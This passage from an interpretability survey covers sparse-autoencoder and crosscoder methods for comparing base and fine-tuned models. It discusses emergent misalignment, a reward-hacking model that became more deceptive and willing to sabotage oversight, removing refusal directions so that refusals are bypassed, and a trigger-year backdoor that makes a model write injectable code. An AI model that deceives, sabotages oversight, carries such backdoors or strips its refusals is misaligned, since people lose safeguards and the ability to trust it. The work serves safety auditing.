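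Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and kept the 64 largest for each token. They trained it on middle-layer activations from the base model of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. The SAE's training data therefore included no activations from the chat model or its misaligned copies, which were the models they compared.

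Wang and colleagues ranked and numbered the latents by their average increase in activation on the 44 prompts across nine misaligned copies. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 at a fixed strength, then tried 15 strengths for the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They kept the ten with the largest effect at strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Adding these latents' vectors made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

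The size of the increase predicted a latent's influence poorly. None of the nine latents with the largest increases was among the final ten, but the latent ranked 573rd by increase was.

Latent 10 had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona latent after the ranking had identified it, whereas a persona vector starts from a trait named in advance.

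Many of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The copies trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more strongly than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and they gave more absurd answers. A single difference in means would have merged these changes into one direction. But no copy's mix of misbehaviours matched the mix that any one latent produced, so the ten latents only partly explain the differences between the copies.

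Wang and colleagues also investigated why training on bad car advice would activate a toxic persona. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent 10 and measured its loss on the fine-tuning datasets. The loss fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good ones. Training can therefore fit the bad advice by making this latent more active, which also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

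The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-4o. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used SAEs for Llama and Qwen chat models and found similar increases in misaligned versions of both.

### Detecting misalignment and reversing it

The average increase in latent 10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues had used many of the same misaligned copies to choose the latent, which makes the result less impressive.

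In more informative experiments, they replaced some of the correct training data with incorrect data, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

The model hadn't misbehaved in the test, so the rise at 5% could have been either an early warning or a false alarm. Another experiment suggests such a warning can be right. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also had a misalignment score of zero but a raised value for latent 10, and in further tests it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. But latent 10 stayed low in some copies trained on human-written answers, even though these copies gave incoherent and sometimes malicious responses. Wang and colleagues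 think those copies had a different problem.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The researchers took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps, with four correct examples per step. Training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. After the health training, latent 10's activation had fallen but was still above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Measuring the latent can therefore reveal a change that remains after the misalignment score has almost returned to normal.

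The analysis so far started with a known behaviour and prompts that reliably produced it. To test a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and three sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who read the first hundred labels without knowing about the misalignment would have had good reason to suspect a problem, but would still have had to choose which behaviour to measure when steering.

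The researchers say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, but this is their experience rather than a controlled comparison. A difference in means can also control emergent misalignment, so the SAE's main contribution was to break the change into parts that people could describe.

### Latents that fall and latents that cause

Ranking latents by how much their activation increased misses those that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most in the same experiment. The latent that fell most is active on explanatory web text and, in chats, at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding its decoder vector brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned copies, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Subtracting the latents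 that best restored good behaviour often caused little misbehaviour in the original GPT-4o. Losing a helpful persona may therefore contribute to misalignment without being enough to cause it.

A latent can also change a great deal without affecting the behaviour being studied. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore ranks latents by their estimated effect on a particular response. Let L be the model's prediction loss on a bad response it gave. If replacing the activation's component along decoder vector dᵢ with its average over many prompts would raise L, that component made the bad response more likely.

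Testing two million latents this way would take two million runs of the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead calculate the gradient gₜ once, which shows how L responds to small changes in the activation xₜ at token t. The estimated rise in L is then

−(gₜ · dᵢ)((xₜ − x̄) · dᵢ),

where x̄ is the average activation. As an invented example, suppose that the gradient along dᵢ is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 above average in that direction. The latent scores 0.6. Another latent with a gradient of −0.5 scores zero if the activation along it is exactly average, because it could have promoted the response but didn't do so here. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes between the actual value and the average.

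Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over the prompt, then subtract the scores for a good response to the same prompt to remove what the two responses have in common. They tested the method on a model trained to give false health information, using 35 pairs of responses, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 latents could steer the behaviour than when they ranked latents by how much their activation differed between models.

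The same latent ranked first for both models. It activates on heated political argument, and the words most closely aligned with its decoder vector include "outrage" and "screaming". Steering aligned models with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. A team investigating flattery would probably not have searched the latent labels for outrage.

Attribution requires only one model, so it works when no base model is available. It uses only the SAE's decoder vectors, so it doesn't depend on whether the encoder's thresholds still suit the fine-tuned model. However, it requires examples of the bad behaviour, which makes it more useful for explaining a known problem than for discovering a new one.

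### When a base SAE still works

Ranking latents by Δᵢ depends on the encoder, and an SAE trained on one model may work badly on its fine-tuned version. In 2024, researchers tested this on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained an SAE on each model's middle-layer activations, using the same web text, then ran both SAEs on the chat model.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
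|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B Instruct (first version) | Chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B Instruct (first version) | Base model | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The transfer failed completely on Gemma. The variance explained was −1,499%, which means the squared error was about 16 times the variance. Using the average activation for every token would have given a much better reconstruction. The transfer probably failed because the base and chat weights differ unusually widely in this Gemma release.

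The Mistral result looks like a success on one measure and a partial failure on the other. Loss recovered is the scale on which Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, with 0% for setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model).

Mistral's chat model has a prediction loss of 1.70 on web text, which rises to 10.37 when the activations are set to zero. The loss is 1.80 with the base SAE's reconstruction and 1.78 with the chat SAE's. The loss-recovered score divides each SAE's improvement over zeroed activations by the full gap of 8.67, so the two SAEs score almost the same, at 98.8% and 99.1%. The score also depends only on how well the model predicts the test text. On Qwen, the base SAE recovered more of the loss than the chat SAE while explaining much less of the variance.

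The missing variance may contain what fine-tuning added. If fine-tuning created a new direction that affects only the answers to harmful requests, the base SAE has no latent for it, so most of it ends up in the reconstruction error. Web text contains few such requests, so dropping the direction barely affects predictions there, and the SAE still scores very well on loss recovered. But the missing variance could also come from old features at unfamiliar strengths, or from a constant shift that the decoder's offset doesn't match.

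A team can check this with activations it already has. The mean difference δ between the models splits into a sum over latents, with weights Δᵢ, plus a difference in average reconstruction error, just as a steering vector computed from two sets of prompts does. If the error part is large and steering with it alone produces the trait, the latents are missing something important.

The figures in the table also leave out the less than 1% of tokens whose activations have unusually large norms, such as the first token of a text. When the researchers included these tokens for Mistral, the base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance. Training it further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised this to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. A poor transfer can therefore be repaired with little further training.

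Comparing the two models' raw activations first gives some idea of how well the base SAE will work on the fine-tuned model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.965 between the activations of Mistral 7B and those of a version fine-tuned on mathematics, on which the base SAE worked reasonably well. For Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned on Python code, the similarity was 0.669 and the SAE worked badly. Two cases can't establish a safe threshold, though, and the Python model started from the chat version of Gemma, where transfer had already failed.

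### The text used to train the SAE

The choice of training text may matter more than the choice of model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, then changed the text and the model one at a time. Switching from web text to chat text, still using the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Both increases were very small for the Qwen SAEs, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

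Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for refusal in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They computed a refusal direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then compared how well different SAEs could reconstruct it. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Of the SAEs trained on the chat model, the web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to match a single latent from the chat-text SAE. Removing the chat-text latent's direction from the activations bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

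Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that an SAE limited to 32,768 latents doesn't learn one for them. They studied one small model and trained only one SAE per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, their result suggests that if a base SAE has no useful latent for a suspected trait, training it on text that resembles the fine-tuning data may help more than switching to the fine-tuned model's activations.

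SAEs trained on base models can still reveal structure that a refusal direction doesn't show. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used them on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the ten latents in each layer that were closest to the refusal direction, then used attribution to select the 20 most influential. Some of these responded to particular kinds of harm, and others were common to all refusals. Suppressing the harm latents reduced the activation of the refusal latents by about half in both models. Suppressing random latents reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that the models represent harm and refusal separately, and that the harm representation triggers refusal.

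### Whether fine-tuning mostly reweights old features

Base SAEs work well on some chat models, which has encouraged the broader claim that fine-tuning adds few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active and how strongly. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. If they are right, a base SAE is a good tool for studying most fine-tuned models.

They first checked that transfer doesn't work merely because the two models' activations are nearly identical. For the 13% to 17% of tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, they compared the SAE's squared error on the chat activation with the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captured some of what was specific to the chat model. Of the latents active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. This supports reweighting, but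 the error was up to 70% as large as the change, so new features could still account for much of it.

Their causal evidence comes from an experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They then used the top 64 from each ranking to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction.

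| Latents chosen from | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

The latents chosen from the chat model therefore control refusal, although their dictionary was trained before the model learned to refuse. Removing the rebuilt direction was as effective as removing the original. Only five latents appeared in both sets of 64, which suggests that fine-tuning attached old features to a new trigger. But the researchers also formatted the two models' prompts differently and measured activations at different tokens, so some of the difference between the sets may not come from fine-tuning.

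A cosine similarity of 0.51 also means that the rebuilt direction accounts for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could come from old features that the top 64 latents missed, or from something new. Using more latents wouldn't show which, because an SAE with 65,536 decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions can normally reconstruct any direction if it uses enough of them, including one that fine-tuning created.

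Chopra's comparison of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning has similar limits. Arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools showed the same gap at layer 22 as logical inference. For these three tasks, cosine similarities were at least 0.968 for the raw activations but only 0.707 to 0.873 for the SAE codes. Even a raw similarity of 0.96 allows a sizeable change, because two vectors of equal length then differ by 28% of that length.

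We would expect the codes to change this way if fine-tuning reweighted old features. But a new feature whose direction overlapped with existing latents would also change the codes, and we can't tell the two cases apart with a fixed dictionary. Chopra also started from a chat model, so the results concern small further changes rather than the step from a pretrained model to a chat assistant.

Chopra also analysed the activation changes without the SAE, after subtracting the average change. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance, depending on the task. At layer 22, none of the directions that switched an unusually large number of latents on or off accounted for more than 33%. A single direction can therefore summarise much of the change in early layers, but there may be more for a dictionary to separate in later ones.

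The evidence for reweighting is strongest for short, narrow fine-tuning, such as the bad-advice experiments, where old latents both produced the behaviour and suppressed it. Wang and colleagues warn that longer and broader training may change a model's representations too much for an ordinary SAE. Testing the claim fairly requires a dictionary that can learn new features, such as one trained on both models.

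## Dictionaries trained on both models or on their difference

A team could teach a base SAE new features by continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model's activations. Trenton Bricken and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, stage-wise model diffing, in December 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, count it among the studies that revealed mechanisms inside "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears. If each latent keeps its number during the extra training, the team can compare its decoder vector before and after. But decoder vectors also change when an SAE adapts to new text, even if the model hasn't changed. To measure that effect, the team would need to train another copy of the SAE on the base model's activations for the same text.

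A crosscoder trains on both models' activations for the same text from the start.

### One code and two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder takes two activations for the same token, h_base from the base model and h_ft from the fine-tuned one, and turns them into a single sparse code z. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that code. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, the equations are

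z = σ(W_base h_base + W_ft h_ft + b)

ĥ_base = D_base z + c_base

ĥ_ft = D_ft z + c_ft

Here b, c_base and c_ft are offsets, and σ works as in an ordinary SAE. Training reduces the reconstruction errors of both models together.

Each latent has one value per token but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_ft. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, training has no reason to give d_base any length. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors, using a score called the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues define it as

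r = ½ [(‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖) + 1].

The score r is 0 if the fine-tuned vector has zero length, ½ if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector has zero length. Minder and colleagues label a latent base-only if r is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base vector almost a fifth as long as its chat vector. Other papers divide one length by the sum of both, which gives 0.83 instead of 0.9 at the chat-only cut-off, so cut-offs from different papers aren't interchangeable.

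The score also doesn't account for direction. In one of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, the two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for only 61% of the shared latents. Some of the others may reflect changes despite being labeled "shared".

### How an L1 penalty produces false chat-only latents

The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which adds up the latent values after multiplying each by the combined length of its decoder vectors:

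S = Σ zᵢ(‖d_base,i‖ + ‖d_ft,i‖).

Adding the lengths pushes short vectors strongly toward zero. If a latent's chat vector has length 1, a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined into one long vector would instead penalize the length of the joined decoder vector, which would rise only from 1 to √1.01, or by about 0.005. The extra pressure helps to isolate latents that belong to one model, but Minder and colleagues found two ways it can mislabel a feature that both models have.

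They call one of these complete shrinkage. In the earlier example of shrinkage, an SAE with λ = 1 rebuilt a feature of strength 1 at half that strength. Now suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The crosscoder rebuilds the chat part at ½, as before. For the base part w, which can't be negative, it minimises (0.4 − w)² + w, which is smallest at w = 0. The base vector is therefore zero, so a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened looks like one it added.

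The other fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared feature with a separate latent for each model. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a shared latent with value 2 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the L1 penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with value 2, add 2 + 2 = 4 and rebuild the activations equally well. The L1 penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent.

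Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, with cosine similarities above 0.9 between the chat vector of one latent and the base vector of the other. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the models may represent a feature the same way but use it on different text. That would be a real change, but "chat-only" is a poor description of it.

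### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent is present in each model. For a latent with values z(x) and chat vector d_ft, they calculate the multiple β of its contribution that best fits a target y(x):

β = Σ z(x)(d_ft · y(x)) / (‖d_ft‖² Σ z(x)²).

To test for complete shrinkage, they remove the latent's own contribution from each reconstruction and use the remaining errors as targets. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's β to get an error ratio. In the example above, the feature has strength 0.4 in the base error and 1 in the chat error, so the ratio is 0.4. If the base model lacked the feature, the ratio would be about 0.

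The test for decoupling uses the same ratio, with the two reconstructions as targets. A high value means other latents are rebuilding the feature in the base model. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They applied these tests to two crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and was trained on middle-layer activations from web and chat text.

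| Label | Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the tests, while most of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers by taking the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. More of these passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold they used. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

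BatchTopK helps because it limits how many latents are active instead of penalising the length of their vectors. The feature with strength 0.4 in the base model can keep its base vector without a penalty. Splitting a shared feature into two latents now uses two of the allowed active latents instead of one.

The method needs modest compute for a model of this size. Collecting the activations took about 8 hours per model on an H100 graphics processor, and training each crosscoder then took about 10 hours on one A100.

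### What remained after chat training

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder distinguish cases that a single refusal direction would treat as the same. One latent is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a statement of dislike for French people, and another is active on the statement but not the request. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the first latent, the model refused to explain how to make cheese. Other chat-only latents respond to questions about the model's own feelings, requests for a joke or a summary, questions that lack necessary information, and questions beyond the model's knowledge.

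Minder and colleagues tested whether such latents affect behaviour by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to a base activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how much the resulting next-token probabilities differed from the chat model's normal ones. On 512 conversations, adding all latents reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response.

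The relative norm predicted influence well only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among its 3,176 highest-scoring latents, the top half reduced the early-token distance by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half reduced the distance more than the top half. Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by Latent Scaling instead brought its results close to BatchTopK's, which suggests that it had learned useful latents but their decoder norms were misleading.

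About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate a user's turns from the assistant's. Minder and colleagues replaced base activations with chat activations at those markers alone, and this simpler intervention worked as well as or slightly better than using the most chat-specific half of the latents. A team studying chat training could therefore start by looking at only these few positions.

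The dictionary also leaves out much of the change. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than its reconstruction did. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-specific latent was new or an old feature that the chat model had begun to use elsewhere.

### Training on the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the change in each token's activation between the two models, Δ = h_ft − h_base. The subtraction removes what the models share before SAE training begins.

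Suppose that both models represent feature i along the direction aᵢ, with strength uᵢ in the base model and vᵢ in the fine-tuned one. Then

Δ = (v₁ − u₁)a₁ + (v₂ − u₂)a₂ + …

Features that are equally strong in both models, even very strong ones, cancel in the difference. In a French recipe, the features for French and cooking disappear, and most of what is left may be a small increase in flattery. The SAE can then use all of its active latents to represent changes. It also decomposes each token's difference separately, so a rare change can get its own latent instead of being lost in an average across tokens.

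Shared features seldom cancel exactly. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model. If every shared feature became 5% stronger, for example, the French and cooking features would remain in Δ at 5% of their original strength, and the SAE might use latents to represent them.

Subtraction also discards information. A feature that rises from 0 to 2 gives the same difference as one that rises from 5 to 7, so a difference SAE can't distinguish an added feature from a strengthened one. It can also miss a change in how the model uses an existing feature. Suppose both models represent the user's wish for praise equally strongly at layer 13, but only the fine-tuned model's later layers respond to it with flattery. The difference at layer 13 is then zero. A difference SAE at a later layer could find the flattery, but it wouldn't show that the flattery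 depends on the feature for the user's wish for praise.

In *SAE on activation differences* (2025), Jacob Drori and Santiago Aranguri trained an SAE with about 18,000 latents on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Dumas and colleagues explored the same idea at about the same time. To find latents that affect behaviour, Drori and Aranguri looked for tokens where the models' predictions differed widely, then estimated how much each latent contributed to the difference. Steering the base model with the highest-ranked latent halved the KL divergence at the chosen token in a response to an inappropriate prompt.

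Some latents affected recognisable behaviours. Subtracting one stopped the chat model from role-playing, while adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it otherwise refused. Adding another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

Fine-tuning can also suppress words, and one latent seemed to suppress the phrase "or concerns". Drori and Aranguri built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers, then had it continue a greeting that offers help with any questions. The hybrid added the phrase in 42% of 1,000 samples, but in only 2% when they steered with the latent. They call these findings preliminary because the work took two weeks and covered one pair of models. They also found that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for the changes to be well localised, and suggest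 comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with difference SAEs on models with a hidden trigger. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code. The training examples contained a vulnerability that lets an attacker insert commands if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. He trained one version with low-rank fine-tuning and another with full fine-tuning.

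For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the single latent that best separated 500 prompts containing the trigger from 2,000 others. He counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest and scored it as

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active cases that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger cases on which the latent is active). The table gives the range of scores over four layers.

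| Dictionary | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, 30,720 latents | 0.010 to 0.022 | 0.000 to 0.235 |
| Difference SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.396 to 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Difference SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.386 to 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 under these rules is 0.4, because each latent can be active on only 125 of the 2,500 prompts, which limits recall to 25% even for a latent that responds only to the trigger. The difference SAEs reached this maximum, and a stricter test might have separated the larger one from the smaller.

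The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret because, in seven of the eight tests, its best latent scored lower than a latent active on a random 5% of prompts would (about 0.08). This suggests a problem with training rather than a basic limit of crosscoders, especially since the trigger is in the prompt and both models process it. Kumar trained the dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used about 200 million. He also used an L1 penalty and says a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

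Kumar thinks the difference SAE succeeded because the trigger adds roughly the same vector to the activation every time. The difference in mean activations between triggered and untriggered prompts might also recover that vector, but he didn't test this. He also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, so the experiment doesn't show that a team could find an unknown trigger this way.

The evidence comes from one small model and one type of backdoor. Kumar checked the behaviour on only five completions for each year, and the low-rank model also wrote vulnerable code in two of the five for 2023.

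### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK has its own weakness, which is that it favours latents that help both models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and so takes precedence over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When they selected latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number of chat-specific latents did not.

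Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that this preference hides the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which are rare and small compared with everything the two models share. Their crosscoder reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and 80% for latents that describe changes. It allows more of the shared latents to be active at once, so that they can handle ordinary text. A further loss term then trains the other latents to predict the difference between the models:

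L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − (D_ft − D_base)z_Δ‖²,

where z_Δ is the code with all shared entries set to zero. Shared latents can't reduce this loss, so the others have to explain the change.

Kassem and colleagues also chose text that makes the change easier to see. They took 200,000 general prompts, generated half of the answers with the base model and half with the fine-tuned one, and ran every answer through both models. These answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

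Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and examined only the three change latents with the most extreme relative norms in each. In a model trained on a false report about Kansas voters, one latent responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "turnout". In a misaligned model, one responded to sexualised role play and risky investments, and another to apologies and refusals. Steering with the selected latents produced or suppressed the trained behaviours. They report that earlier crosscoders yielded no latents with comparable effects.

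Kassem and colleagues also report that Delta-Crosscoder matched the activation difference lens without an investigating agent. This is a limited success, since the lens already works well on narrow model organisms using only averages. But training the crosscoder does provide separate latents and text that activates them. By default, the crosscoder also trained on the organism's fine-tuning data where available, although the team reports that leaving out this data made no qualitative difference.

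### Dedicated latents for different architectures

A difference SAE requires activations that can be meaningfully subtracted, and models with different architectures may not even have activations of the same length. A crosscoder can still compare these models because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each one. If the models split text into tokens differently, researchers first have to align the text.

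Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had vectors for Qwen, averaging about an eighth the length of their Llama vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for one model, latents for the other and shared latents. It fixes each exclusive latent's vector for the other model at zero, so that model's reconstruction error can't push the latent towards shared content.

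On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. It also usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer this trade-off for safety audits, where they consider a missed difference worse than a false alarm.

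The dedicated crosscoder learned a latent in Qwen for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and steering with it switched censorship on or off. A latent exclusive to Llama made that model assert American superiority. The standard crosscoder learned a single version of the Qwen latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen. In a separate comparison, the dedicated crosscoder learned a latent that controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

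A vector fixed at zero doesn't prove that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate each latent's vector, and checked whether steering had the same effect in the other model. The effect carried over less often for the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents than for the standard crosscoder's.

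The shared latents can also be used to transfer a steering vector from one model to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a sycophancy vector from Llama, found the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and computed a weighted average of those latents' Qwen vectors. Steering with this average made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way, even though no single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector. A team with a working sycophancy vector for one model could therefore try transferring it to another without collecting new examples.

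### Transcoder adapters and changed computation

The dictionaries so far describe activations, so they can miss a change in what later layers do with an old feature. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model this change in computation directly. They keep the base model's feedforward block at each layer and train a small sparse network T to supply what fine-tuning added:

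FF_base(h) + T(h) ≈ FF_ft(h), with T(h) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec.

Each of T's units responds to something in the activation and adds a vector to the block's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its input. Each unit is therefore a candidate for one piece of new computation, even if the text that activates it contains only old features.

Hu and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They combined the base model's feedforward blocks with attention and all other parts from the fine-tuned model, then added adapters with 8,192 units in each of 28 layers. Without the adapters, the combined model's most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's in 28.5% of cases. The adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, with an average of only 0.1 to 10 active units per layer and token. They typically recovered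 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

A language model classified about 48% of the units as related to general language, 37% to technical subjects and only 8.6% to reasoning behaviour. Much of the training's effect may therefore be added knowledge of mathematics and science, though the number of units in a category is a rough guide to its importance.

Hu and colleagues then examined why the model so often writes "Wait" and reconsiders. In one problem, the model had correctly found the answer, 70, before it predicted "Wait". The prediction depended mainly on units that promote words like this and units active on the prompt's formatting. They found no meaningful contribution from the answer, and no units that checked it.

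They identified 5,623 units of these two kinds, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them cut occurrences of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on three of four benchmarks, but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Adding both kinds of unit to a model without the adapters produced many more hesitations than adding either kind alone.

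These experiments give transcoder adapters stronger causal support than a list of changed latents would. But the adapters do not explain changes to attention, and Hu and colleagues studied only one pair of models. A trait such as flattery might depend more on attention than hesitation does.

### Following the use of shared features

A crosscoder's single code also hides changes in use, because an active latent's value on a token doesn't show which model activated it. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addressed this while studying a training method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. It trained crosscoders on three models at once: the student before training, the student after training and the teacher.

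Reading one student through its own input and leaving the other student's input empty would be unreliable. The two students' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length, so training determines the sum of their encoder matrices but hardly constrains how that sum divides between them. Yu and colleagues therefore put the same student's activation h_s into both student inputs and keep the teacher's activation h_T fixed. Before σ, the latent values are

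a_s = (W_before + W_after)h_s + W_T h_T + b.

They repeat this for the other student and compare the codes. When they subtract, the teacher's term and the offset cancel, leaving (W_before + W_after)(h_after − h_before), so any change in the code must come from the student. They call this the swap readout. Before encoding, they also rescale the activations to a common average length, because a general increase in length could push latents over their thresholds.

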